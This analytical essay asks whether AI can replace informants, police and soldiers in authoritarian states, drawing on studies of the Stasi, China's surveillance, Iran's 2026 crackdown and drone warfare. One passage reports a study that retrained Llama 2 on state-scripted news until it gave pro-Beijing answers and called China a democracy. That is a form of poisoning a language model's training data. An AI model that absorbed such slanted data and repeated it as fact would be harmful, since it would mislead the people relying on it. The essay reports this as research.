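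Leaders sometimes refuse good information. East Germany's ruling party had an institute for opinion research and closed it in 1979. A separate institute in Leipzig continued to survey young people but kept the results secret. In its surveys, the share of apprentices who felt strongly attached to East Germany fell from about half in 1985 to less than a fifth in October 1988. Honecker later said he had paid little attention to the Stasi's reports because he could find the same things in the Western press. Preference falsification cannot explain why a leader disregards reports he already has.

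### Why informants invent, flatter and withhold

Suppose Corvia's secret police pay informants 100 crowns for every report of disloyal talk. An informant who has heard nothing all month can either go unpaid or report a colleague's joke as a conspiracy. If the police instead reward informants whose workplaces stay quiet, the same person has a reason not to report a real plan for a strike. The police would like to pay for accuracy, but they use informants because they can't easily check what people say in private.

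*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that some Stasi informants cooperated out of conviction and others for personal benefits, such as help in their careers. The Stasi rarely forced anyone to inform. A believer may unintentionally flatter the regime by treating every complaint as the work of enemies and assuming that everyone else is content. An ambitious informant may accuse a rival. Nearly all informants also had to keep living among the people they reported on, which gave them a reason to pass on only harmless gossip or things the police already knew.

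Yevno Azef, an informant for the Russian secret police, shows how far an informant can mislead an employer. He also led the terrorist wing of the Socialist Revolutionary Party, and betrayed enough of his comrades to keep the police satisfied. In 1904, while the interior ministry was paying him, he helped to organise the assassination of the interior minister, Vyacheslav von Plehve.

The police can check informants by recruiting several who don't know about one another and comparing their reports, or by hiding a microphone in the room. All of this takes staff, and officers have a reason not to look for false reports. An officer who discovers that his best informant has been inventing things for years has to admit that his own reports were wrong too. Software trained on these reports would also learn their distortions.

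### What surveillance did to trust and protest

Informants depend on people talking to one another, and a large network of informants gives people a reason to stop. Lichter and colleagues tested whether the Stasi's network had lasting effects on trust. In the average East German county, 0.38 per cent of the population were informants who actively spied on others, and the share ranged from 0.12 to 1.03 per cent across counties.

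The Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already less trusting, or where they were more trusting, so simply comparing counties could mislead. Lichter and colleagues instead compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, because each Stasi district office chose its own methods while nearly all other policy came from Berlin. They predicted the density of informants in each county from the average in the rest of its district, to exclude purely local reasons for recruiting. They then used two decades of surveys to follow people who had lived in these counties in 1989.

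They found that an increase of one standard deviation in the density of informants, about 70 more in a county of 50,000 people, lowered trust in strangers by about 0.1 standard deviations and the share of people who intended to vote by 4.5 percentage points. It also lowered monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. Turnout was already lower in counties with more informants in the 1990 elections, before East Germans could read their Stasi files, so later revelations about the spying cannot explain all of the damage.

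The estimates depend heavily on the border comparison. Across all counties, people in places with more informants were slightly more trusting, and the relationship became negative only when the researchers compared neighbouring counties. They explain this by saying that the Stasi recruited more informants where people were already more trusting. That is plausible, but it means the result is only as reliable as the border comparison. The estimated economic effects also include those of everything else a zealous district office did, although controlling for political arrests made little difference.

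The study measured trust after the Stasi had gone, so it cannot show how much informants missed in the 1980s. But people who trusted one another less probably said less. If so, recruiting more informants would have made each informant less useful.

Evidence from Poland on whether surveillance prevents protest is weaker. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, had to correct their earlier finding that secret police provoked protest in Upper Silesia, an industrial region. They had counted secret police officers and Solidarity strikes in each municipality. The police may have sent more officers where they expected trouble, so the researchers relied on differences in surveillance that had little to do with local unrest. In the 1950s, the secret police had pressured some Catholic priests into spying and recruiting other informants. The Church had chosen where those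 priests served, and towns with a compromised priest got more surveillance.

Hager and Krakowski originally estimated that each additional officer increased protest by 0.154 standard deviations, but they had left their control variables out of the second stage of the calculation. Including them reduced the estimate to 0.038, with a standard error of 0.050. This result is compatible with no effect, a small reduction in protest, or a moderate increase, and the sample of 216 municipalities is too small to tell which is right.

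Their other finding, that each additional officer reduced sabotage by 0.171 standard deviations, survived the correction. They measured sabotage by how little people produced on Saturdays, when the state expected them to do supposedly voluntary work. Fear of the police seems at least as likely an explanation as union organisers discouraging sabotage to avoid giving the police an excuse to intervene, since the figures end in 1979, a year before Solidarity existed. Slow work on a Saturday was also a sign of discontent that any manager could see and report. If surveillance frightened people into working harder, the government lost that sign, even though workers may have been as unhappy as before.

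## Can AI replace a network of informants?

Software can now do much of the monitoring that informants used to do, because language models can read and sort more messages than any secret police could. Software is less reliable at identifying the few people who will act on their discontent, and frightened people can hide their opinions from it as they do from informants. China has invested heavily in automated surveillance but still uses millions of informants.

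### Four things an informant can do

An informant can overhear a remark, infiltrate a group, judge whether somebody's loyalty is sincere, and make people wary of one another, but much of the work is routine. The political scientist Minxin Pei used local yearbooks to piece together how China's surveillance system works for his book *The Sentinel State* (2024). In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (2024), he told Rachel Cheung that only about 3 per cent of the information from ordinary informants concerns people such as dissidents and followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. The rest is about what is going on in Chinese society. The police also recruit informants of their own. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10 per cent of these infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, 40 per cent watched places such as libraries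 and railway stations, and the other half told their handlers what they had been hearing.

A state can do much of its watching with cameras and phone records. Pei says the Shanghai police know where a traveller from Beijing is as soon as that person turns on their phone. Conversations used to be harder to monitor, because somebody had to read or listen to them. James Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that when Edward Snowden exposed mass data collection by America's National Security Agency, the agency had collected far more than it could analyse and struggled to show Congress any successes. Its best example was a case involving a single donation of $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group.

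Language models have removed much of the need for human censors to interpret messages. Chinese internet users once got past the filters by writing "river crab", which sounds like the word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. Only a human moderator could tell what they meant. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* (2026) reports that Chinese censorship software can now recognise sarcasm, transcribe voice messages and read text turned upside down to hide it. The software still can't hear two friends talking on a walk without their phones, but one of them could be an informant and report the conversation.

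A machine can infiltrate an online group more easily than a church or a workplace. Ball imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that post for months from different American cities, earn the trust of protesters and join their private chat groups. Ball argues that existing language models could do this. A machine still cannot attend a meeting in somebody's flat or, like Yevno Azef, help lead a terrorist organisation while working for the police. Opponents who learn about the personas can also admit only people they have met.

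Machines are worst at judging sincerity. The Insider reports that some Chinese provinces are testing prison cameras that analyse inmates' facial expressions, stress and mood. Such a camera may detect that a prisoner is afraid, but loyal prisoners have reason to be afraid too. A language model with ten years of a man's private messages has more evidence, since it can compare what he wrote to his wife with what he said at party meetings. That helps only if he wrote to her honestly, and people who know that software reads their messages have good reason to avoid writing candidly.

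Informants also spread distrust, as the study of Stasi districts by Lichter and colleagues suggests. A regime that advertises its AI as all-seeing can make even people it isn't monitoring cautious and obedient, at least until they notice the AI's mistakes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a single guard might be observing any inmate at any moment. But people who fear only their phones can leave them in another room and talk freely, which is harder when the person they are talking to might be an informant.

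### One million people and ten real threats

Even a government that could overhear everything would have to decide which remarks were dangerous. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the difficulty of doing this with AI the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Software that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which the police take notice. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, the innocent people whom the software flags, but increases false negatives, the real opponents whom it misses.

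The dilemma is severe because real opponents are rare. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, the base rate, or the share of the population who are real threats, is ten in a million. Their test is 99 per cent accurate, which here means that it correctly classifies 99 per cent of the real threats and 99 per cent of everyone else. On average, it flags 9.9 of the ten threats, along with 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. A flagged person therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of being a real threat.

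Anastasopoulos and Lian's analysis ends there, but the police could run a second test on everyone the first had flagged and act only against people who failed both. If the second test were equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would clear 99 per cent of the innocent people who had been flagged and leave about 100. The table shows this case and some less favourable ones.

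| Tests a person must fail | Real threats flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a real threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three, with independent errors | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Two, where evasion lets half of the real threats pass each test | 2.5 | 100 | 2% |

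The second test greatly reduces the workload. Corvia has 20 million people and, at the same base rate, 200 real threats. One test would produce about 200,000 false alarms. If each took one officer a week to investigate, the false alarms would occupy all 10,000 of Corvia's secret police for 20 weeks. Two independent tests would leave about 2,000 false alarms, which the same officers could clear in about a day.

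Independence is hard to achieve, however. Suppose a history teacher in Corvia reads about past uprisings and keeps in touch with former pupils, some of whom have become activists. A program that analyses her messages flags her, and so does one that analyses her phone's location, because she visits the people she writes to. If a language model then reviews her file, it uses the same misleading evidence.

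A human reviewer may not help either, because an officer who approves every name on the screen adds no information. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six surveillance and policing systems in countries ranging from the United States to China, and found that users often followed human oversight procedures so poorly that the procedures had no effect.

The history teacher has no idea that her habits look suspicious, so she doesn't change them, but someone organising a strike has every reason to find out what the software looks for and avoid it. The test may therefore remain 99 per cent accurate on innocent people while becoming much less accurate on the people it is meant to find.

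An informant in the teacher's school would be a better second check than another program. Informants make many mistakes, but they make them out of grudges, greed or a wish to please, which have little to do with her phone records. Automated screening could therefore replace most informants while making a few well-placed ones more valuable to a ruler.

### Would better AI remove the trade-off?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that it would not, because dissent is rare, people adapt, and officials distort the data.

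The argument from rarity proves less than its proponents claim. They write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but better software can change the error rates used in that arithmetic. Suppose a population of a million contains about ten real threats. If a test caught nearly all of them and wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would produce about ten false alarms, and about half of the people it flagged would be real threats. The police would still have to balance missed threats against false alarms when setting the threshold, but this would hardly limit them.

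A test of political intentions may never be as accurate as matching a face to a photograph, because the intention may not exist yet when the test is run. In Kuran's model, a clerk may decide to join a revolt only on the day itself, after seeing two colleagues protest, so no amount of data about him would reveal the decision beforehand.

The other two reasons are stronger. People do adapt to surveillance. Protesters in Hong Kong used masks, umbrellas and laser pointers against cameras, and Chinese companies have responded with software that recognises people by their walk. The Insider gives its accuracy as more than 90 per cent at up to 50 metres. That is impressive for finding one known person but would produce many mistakes in a crowd. Officials also still have reasons to distort the records the software learns from, by suppressing alerts when superiors demand stability or inflating them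 when superiors demand vigilance.

A ruler may not need an accurate way to identify disloyal people if he doesn't mind punishing innocent ones. In Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, the police use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and detained another 706 on criminal charges, which together made up about two-thirds of the people flagged.

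Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that mistakes on this scale cause a backlash, and in some circumstances they probably do. But people may tolerate mistakes with milder consequences. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) surveyed people about hypothetical cases in which software wrongly flagged air passengers, and found that they accepted surprisingly many such errors. However, extra questions at an airport are much less serious than being sent to a camp, and the respondents knew they were answering a survey.

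Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI works well on people the police already suspect. For example, if the police have a list of 10,000 suspects and one in every 100 is a real threat, the original 99 per cent test flags 99 real threats and 99 innocent people. Their claim is therefore much stronger for a government searching a whole population for unknown opponents than for one keeping track of opponents it already knows.

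### What censorship does to the training data

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang (2026) tested whether censorship software works less well when people censor themselves. The software is trained on examples of what people write, so if they have stopped writing what they think, it has few examples of dissent to learn from.

In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), Henry Farrell describes a study in which Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. Yang then examined how well AI could identify sensitive posts when it had learned from data that censorship and fear had already thinned out. Its accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. According to the abstract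 in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the fall was larger in crises, because people then say things they had previously kept to themselves. Crises are also when a censor would most need the software.

Adding more Weibo posts hardly improved accuracy, but adding Chinese speakers' posts from Twitter, which the Chinese government does not censor, improved it significantly. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Yang and a co-author argue that data from democracies therefore help autocracies build repressive AI.

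This remedy makes the weakness less serious, because a government can collect foreign posts at little cost and developers already train large language models on text from all over the world. The remedy is imperfect because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, people on foreign platforms write about politics somewhat differently from people at home, who keep inventing new puns and euphemisms. A model trained on exiles' complaints may still miss a joke that started in a Corvian factory last week.

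Governments can also create the opposite problem by filling the training data with propaganda. In a later study co-led by Yang, researchers took Meta's language model Llama 2 13B, which had seen almost no Chinese state media, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Fortune (2026) reports that the retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time. After 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy. The study did not test surveillance, but a ruler who asked such a model whether his people were content would have reason to doubt the answer.

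Some economists expected authoritarian governments to have an advantage in data. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* that state surveillance gives Chinese firms large datasets that improve their AI, which in turn improves surveillance. This is compatible with Yang's results, which concern different data. A police state can have excellent data for recognising its citizens' faces but poor data on what they think, because fear changes what they write.

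### Facial recognition and protest

Facial recognition can discourage protest without predicting who will take part, because people know the police can identify them afterwards. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in China by combining news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms.

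They first found that the police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next three months rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology works, since the places with the most AI often have the most unrest.

Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which local officials can't control. Thunder or heavy rain can change the chance that people in a city protest, especially on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China. The researchers identified the conditions that usually went with unrest, then tested whether those conditions led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition.

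An additional standard deviation of facial recognition AI reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter, and the same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by half. For example, if the weather would otherwise have led to eight more incidents, it would lead to six with the additional AI and four with both. Cameras alone had no such effect. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better local government.

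Police purchases of AI were not random, unlike the weather. A force that bought a lot of AI may also have recruited more informants or trained its officers better, which would not appear in the contracts. The study therefore provides good evidence that some combination of measures including facial recognition reduced unrest, but weaker evidence of how much the software contributed.

The data also cover a period of mostly small and local unrest. In November 2022, two years after the data end, protests against covid lockdowns broke out in several Chinese cities. Pei told Cheung that they caught Beijing by surprise, partly because they began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty and those in Shanghai had to wait for instructions. The authorities later detained some of the protesters, but in the first hours identifying people was of little use without an official willing to give an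 order. Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code for women, but Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that they did not prevent millions of people from joining the uprising of January 2026.

David Yang and Yuchtman (2025), who also co-wrote *AI-tocracy*, cite press reports from Myanmar, Uganda and Zambia about governments using imported surveillance technology. Pei doubts that buyers can reproduce China's results. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he says that other autocracies can import the equipment but not the Communist Party's organisation, which reaches into workplaces and neighbourhoods and so can recruit informants who mostly work without pay.

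### Has China needed fewer people?

Pei estimates that ordinary informants make up between 0.7 and 1.1 per cent of China's population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people, not counting the police's own informants. The Stasi's 173,081 domestic informants were about 1 per cent of East Germans. China therefore has roughly the same proportion of informants as East Germany did, despite having far better technology. However, Pei's figure is a rough extrapolation from local yearbooks, and many of these informants may report very little.

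China has few police for its size. Pei puts the number in uniform at about 2 million, or one for every 700 people. He calculates that China would need about 8.5 million secret police to match East Germany's ratio, though the Stasi's 1989 figures imply closer to 7.7 million. The actual number of secret police is unknown. In *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, Pei (2024) notes that little information exists about the size of the two services that do this work. He attributes the small numbers mainly to how surveillance is organised, since universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees do much that secret police would otherwise have to do.

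Watching known suspects takes a lot of labour. Pei estimates that two official blacklists contain between 7.3 and 12.7 million people. The police run one of them, which covers about 5 million. Pei told the Asia Experts Forum in *Professor Minxin Pei on his book "The Sentinel State"* that officers dislike this list because of the visits and paperwork. Around politically sensitive dates, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Doing this for 1 per cent of the people on the lists would take between 365,000 and 635,000 watchers. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if economic trouble added another 1 per cent of the population to the people it has to monitor.

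The equipment also creates work. Facial-recognition cameras stop working properly when dirty, and China is dusty, so somebody has to keep cleaning them. Local governments pay about 85 per cent of the cost of domestic security, and many are short of money. Pei expects them to cut technology before informants.

The authorities in Xinjiang hired large numbers of people just after introducing big-data surveillance. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2018), the researcher Adrian Zenz dated the data systems to 2014 and 2015 and the main expansion of manpower to 2016 and 2017. Zenz and James Leibold reported in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief* (2017) that the region advertised 90,866 security jobs between August 2016 and July 2017, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009, after deadly riots in the regional capital. About 95 per cent of the jobs were for assistant police,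 most of them poorly trained, and were linked to some 7,500 new neighbourhood police stations. In a 2023 briefing, the Uyghur Human Rights Project conservatively estimated that by 2017 Xinjiang had 478 police and security posts per 100,000 people, compared with 212 in China as a whole.

Beraja and colleagues, by contrast, found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments across China were hiring fewer officers, and more of their recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is the best evidence that AI has saved police labour, but it concerns new hires, so it does not show that any police force shrank.

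The two findings are consistent if governments in the two cases wanted different things. An ordinary prefecture could use facial recognition to keep the same level of control with fewer patrols. Xinjiang's leaders wanted to check, question and detain a far larger share of the population. A computer could list 24,412 people in a week, but police had to find and detain them, so better software increased the demand for police.

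Language models may have changed this since Pei collected his data. The Insider reports that Chinese internet companies no longer need many human moderators, and now use people mainly to train the systems and decide the hardest political cases. It gives no figures for the jobs lost. The moderators worked for companies such as Tencent and ByteDance, so replacing them reduces the cost of censorship without reducing the number of police or informants.

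Russia is much further behind. The Insider reports that only about 7 per cent of Russia's 15 million surveillance cameras were connected to AI in May 2026. The FSB, the country's security service, hired a company in Kazan to build a system that would read the news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. The company, which had won its state contracts through ties to former senior officials, never got the system to work.

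## Can machines do the arresting, guarding and fighting?

Machines can already do much of the killing in a war, with a few people controlling them. They are much worse at arresting people, searching homes, running prisons and keeping order in the streets, which make up most of a police state's daily work.

Suppose software in Corvia correctly identifies a strike organiser. Somebody still has to drive to his flat, get past the neighbours, search the drawers, take him to a cell and feed him. Lian calls this the last-mile problem, delivery firms' term for the final stretch to a customer's door, and expects AI to raise autocrats' costs in unexpected ways. It could do so by finding more people to arrest, as in Xinjiang, because police officers who know that a ruler needs them can ask for more in return.

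A ruler can also use AI to watch the police. Nagawa's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* is about officials who stall, but its argument could also apply to police. A tracker in a patrol car could show that two policemen had stopped for an hour on the way to an arrest. Such monitoring works as long as most of the police obey. If a whole station refuses, the ruler needs other armed people to arrest them.

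Some punishments hardly need police. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how, in 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest about a banking scandal. A few people at keyboards did work that would otherwise have required officers at every railway station. But the codes worked only because staff checked them at the doors and most people complied.

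### Iran from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in the custody of Iran's morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. The government suppressed the months of "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests that followed and installed its dress-code cameras. Police and approved citizens could also use an app to report unveiled women in cars, and the car's owner then received a text threatening to impound it. Global Issues' *Iran protests* (2025) reported that UN investigators condemned this app-based repression in March 2025.

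Cameras and text messages cost little, but somebody still had to tow the car or detain the driver. Iranian women kept appearing in public without headscarves. In December 2024 the government suspended a much harsher dress-code law days before it was due to take effect.

Protests over the economy began in Iran on 28 December 2025 and soon spread to all 31 provinces. According to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026), President Masoud Pezeshkian at first called for dialogue. On the evening of 8 January, with millions of people in the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines, and the killing increased sharply soon afterwards. The next day the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to act "without any restraint".

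Special police units, the Revolutionary Guards, Basij militiamen and plain-clothes agents carried out the crackdown. Witnesses saw security forces firing shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns into crowds, and videos show some of them on motorcycles chasing people. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that the regime used foreign Shia militias, and conclude that it survived through extreme violence, not technological control. They are probably right about what happened in the streets, but the blackout was also technological control. It took few people to impose and kept protesters in one city from learning what was happening in the next.

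The death toll is still uncertain. On 21 January the authorities announced 3,117 deaths, including members of the security forces. By then Iran Human Rights had documented at least 3,428 killings in *Iran Protests Death Toll* (2026) and warned that the real number was much higher. In *The Crimson Winter*, a record of the first 50 days, the Iranian human rights news agency HRANA confirms 7,007 deaths, 207 of them among military and government forces, and lists another 11,744 cases under review. The *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* gives estimates of roughly 12,000 to 20,000 deaths by mid-January. Iran International, a television channel based abroad, gives the highest figure, more than 36,500 deaths on 8 and 9 January alone, according to Al-Monitor's *Rights group says confirmed Iran protest toll over 6000* (2026). HRANA's 7,007 is the best-documented minimum.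 UN investigators have given no estimate of their own because Iran has not let them in.

HRANA also counted 53,777 arrests in the same 50 days. That is about eight for every protester or child whose death it had confirmed, or about three if every case under review turns out to be a protester's death. In mid-January, heavily armed units patrolled several towns on foot and in armoured vehicles. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* reported severe restrictions on movement from the evening onwards in many cities.

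Enough armed men obeyed to keep the government in power. Neither the protesters nor his own guards had removed Khamenei, the supreme leader, when an American and Israeli air strike killed him on 28 February. His son succeeded him.

### How many people a drone needs

A drone still needs a crew on the ground. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping a single Predator in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people, including pilots working in shifts, mechanics, and analysts who watched the video. It said an F-16 fighter's mission took fewer than 100.

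Small drones need far fewer people. A Ukrainian team flying an explosive drone through video goggles usually has two to four members, one of whom prepares the explosives. Ukraine attacked Russian airbases in June 2025 with 117 drones hidden in lorries, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own operator.

Software is letting each operator control more drones. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using programs that let drones coordinate an attack among themselves. A typical mission used three drones and three people, down from the nine people it would previously have needed. In an American military exercise in 2021, one person supervised more than 100 small ground and air robots, although other people had to set them out and change their batteries.

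Those other people limit the savings. If one operator controls k drones, and each drone needs m people to repair, load and transport it, the number of people per drone is

1/k + m.

Suppose m is 0.5. Going from one drone per operator to ten reduces the number of people per drone from 1.5 to 0.6, but going from ten to 100 reduces it only to 0.51. After that, better piloting software makes almost no difference, and the army has to automate the workshop to reduce the number much further.

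Machines can also take ground. Severini (2026), in *War by Other Means*, describes an attack near the Ukrainian town of Lyptsi in December 2024 in which dozens of machines overran Russian positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter. Soldiers piloted the machines remotely, and no Ukrainian was on the battlefield. Severini expects people to move into support roles behind the front, where they maintain, refine and train the machines. Both sides in Ukraine have since used fully autonomous drones that killed soldiers. But most drones still need a link to an operator, and jamming is so common that both armies fly some of them on long fibre-optic cables, which limit their range.

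Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024 and still needed a large army. In January 2025 Zelensky said its armed forces numbered 880,000, and commanders were short of infantry to hold the front. But fighting Russia is much harder than what most rulers would need machines to do at home. A crowd in Corvia's capital has no jammers, air defences or artillery, so drones that perform poorly at the front might work well against it.

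### Police robots

*The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) describes Chinese police robots that patrol public places and scan faces. When one finds a wanted person, it follows that person until officers arrive. Other models knock suspects over or fire a net. American police forces have bought robot dogs, some with an arm that can open doors. New York tried a 400-pound robot in the Times Square subway station but withdrew it in early 2024, after a trial in which officers had to accompany it.

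These machines mostly save the police from watching or travelling. In *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, Weber (2025) likens Chinese officers to drone pilots because they hand tasks to AI and work from command centres. Police in Chula Vista, California, send drones ahead of patrol cars, and the department has said that roughly a fifth of the flights made it unnecessary to send a car, which means an officer still had to go in the other cases.

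Humanoid robots could in principle use the same stairs, doors and handcuffs as a police officer. In November 2025 the Chinese company UBTech won a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million) to supply them to border crossings with Vietnam, where their work was to include guiding travellers and patrolling. Those tasks are much simpler than restraining a frightened man without breaking his arm or letting him reach a knife. It is easier to build a machine that can kill him than one that can arrest him. In Dallas in 2016, police cornered a gunman who had murdered five officers. After hours of failed negotiations, they killed him with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot because arresting him was too dangerous.

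Prisons are easier to automate than arrests because the state designs the building. Doors can lock electronically and cameras can monitor the cells, but prisoners still fall ill, fight, hide things and refuse to move.

A rough calculation for Corvia shows where the labour goes. Iran's 53,777 arrests equalled about 0.06 per cent of its population, and the same share of Corvia's population would be 12,000 people. With an assumed 35-hour working week, filling one post day and night takes about five people. The other assumptions are in the table, and all are invented.

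| Task | Assumption | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting 12,000 people in 50 days | Four officers spend four hours on each arrest | 800 |
| Guarding them | One post for every 50 prisoners | 1,200 |
| Holding the streets | Five people at each of 2,000 junctions | 50,000 |

Arresting and guarding 12,000 people takes only a small part of Corvia's 100,000-strong apparatus. Detaining 1 per cent of the population in the same 50 days would take about 13,000 officers and 20,000 guards. Holding the streets takes by far the most people, and drones can do only part of that work, although it looks like the easiest task to automate. A drone can watch a junction all night if somebody changes its battery. It can also film or shoot a man who breaks curfew and ignores the loudspeaker, but it can't take him home.

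### Cheap killing and cheap arrests

A ruler who can easily kill people but not easily arrest them is less able to threaten punishments that fit the offence. Police can hold somebody for an hour, a week or ten years, and for longer if the person offends again. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to shoot every woman without a headscarf. Iran's rulers were willing to kill thousands of people when they thought their power was at stake, but they could not get women to obey the dress code.

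Killing opponents also gives up the benefits of arresting them. A prisoner can name other members of a group, sign a confession for television, or go home frightened and warn friends to keep quiet. If the software flags the wrong person, the police can reverse an arrest but not a killing. People who expect to be killed for protesting peacefully have little more to lose by attacking a police station.

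South Korea shows how much a ruler may need the milder kind of force. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to take over the National Assembly. Staff and politicians barricaded the doors and pushed soldiers back. The soldiers did not fire, and within hours the members had voted to end martial law. Tokson argues that machines would have felt no shame and would have obeyed. But the soldiers had to clear a building full of unarmed people. With machines that could only watch or shoot, Yoon could have stopped the vote only by killing members of parliament.

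More accurate weapons would only partly solve this. Unlike a machine gun, a drone that recognises faces could kill one strike leader and spare the crowd. That might frighten other leaders into giving up, but the drone would be of little use against thousands of people who each broke a minor rule. Machines that could arrest people safely would change a ruler's position more than better killing machines would, because they could enforce minor rules every day as well as end an uprising.

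### Riflemen, drones and rebels

Some writers think that the ability to kill cheaply will be enough to change politics. The online essay *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* starts from a familiar account of European history, in which armoured horsemen favoured aristocracy until gunpowder gave large numbers of ordinary men the advantage. Rulers who needed masses of riflemen had to take some account of what those men wanted. The essay suggests that smart weapons could end this dependence, because a state's ability to produce them may have little to do with its popularity. Such a state could ignore mass protests, though individual hackers and saboteurs might still do it serious damage. Severini similarly argues that draft-dodging, desertion and mutiny stop being problems for a state whose soldiers are mostly robots.

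However, a commenter on the essay points out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of cavalry by about 1500, centuries before most of Europe had anything like democracy. Another says that Athens depended on well-trained heavy infantry rather than a mass of interchangeable men. On that view, political power goes to whichever group is hard for an army to replace and is large and organised enough to make demands. Drone warfare might then favour thousands of young engineers, or the few executives and specialists who control the best AI.

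Other replies concern what happens after the fighting. One commenter argues that no number of robots could protect a mine from a truly hostile population unless its owner was willing to kill or drive out the people living nearby. The essay's defenders answer that a ruler willing to do this might need only the mine. Much of their disagreement is about how many people a ruler would be willing to kill.

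Rebels can use drones too. In Myanmar, groups fighting the military government dropped bombs from converted commercial drones, and they captured many army bases in an offensive that began in October 2023. In Syria, rebels used home-made drones in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Asad, Hafez al-Asad's son, in December 2024, although the refusal of many government soldiers to fight probably mattered more. A regime that still posts men at road junctions is especially exposed, because a rebel can kill them from several kilometres away with a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. This gives the ruler another reason to replace them with machines.

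The rebels' advantage may not last. By 2025 Myanmar's army had bought large numbers of drones and jammers and was retaking towns. A state can usually buy more of both than its opponents can, and it can press its neighbours to stop selling parts to them. Rebels also need somewhere to build drones and practise flying them. Myanmar's rebels had mountains and territory outside the army's control, but a group in Corvia's capital would have to do both in areas watched by the president's cameras.

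## Which people would an automated apparatus still depend on?

Corvia's president depends on engineers to run the cameras that watch the capital, and cannot tell whether they are doing it honestly. In *The AI Autocrat*, Gunitsky and Schneier (2026) argue that this dependence on engineers is the weak point of automated dictatorship. Engineers may be easier to replace than that argument implies, because AI is becoming able to do their work. A ruler whose country makes neither advanced models nor chips would still depend on the foreigners who make them.

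### Watching officials more closely

Officials can resist unlawful orders partly because politicians cannot see exactly what officials want or do. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa argues that AI is removing this protection by merging records that were once kept in separate systems. In Corvia, for example, software could compare how long each clerk in a ministry takes to process eviction orders and ordinary permits, and identify a clerk who is slow only with evictions. She may be obstructing them, or the evictions in her district may be complicated, but punishing her would frighten her colleagues either way.

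Gunitsky's main example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese system for catching corrupt officials. Chen reports in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that it operated in only 30 counties and cities, while China has more than 2,800 county-level governments. Gunitsky thinks the system probably worked too well for local governments to tolerate. Chen raises that explanation only as a question in the headline, and describes officials' resistance as one of many challenges. The case shows that local officials can obstruct a local trial, but not that they could defeat a system the national leadership insisted on.

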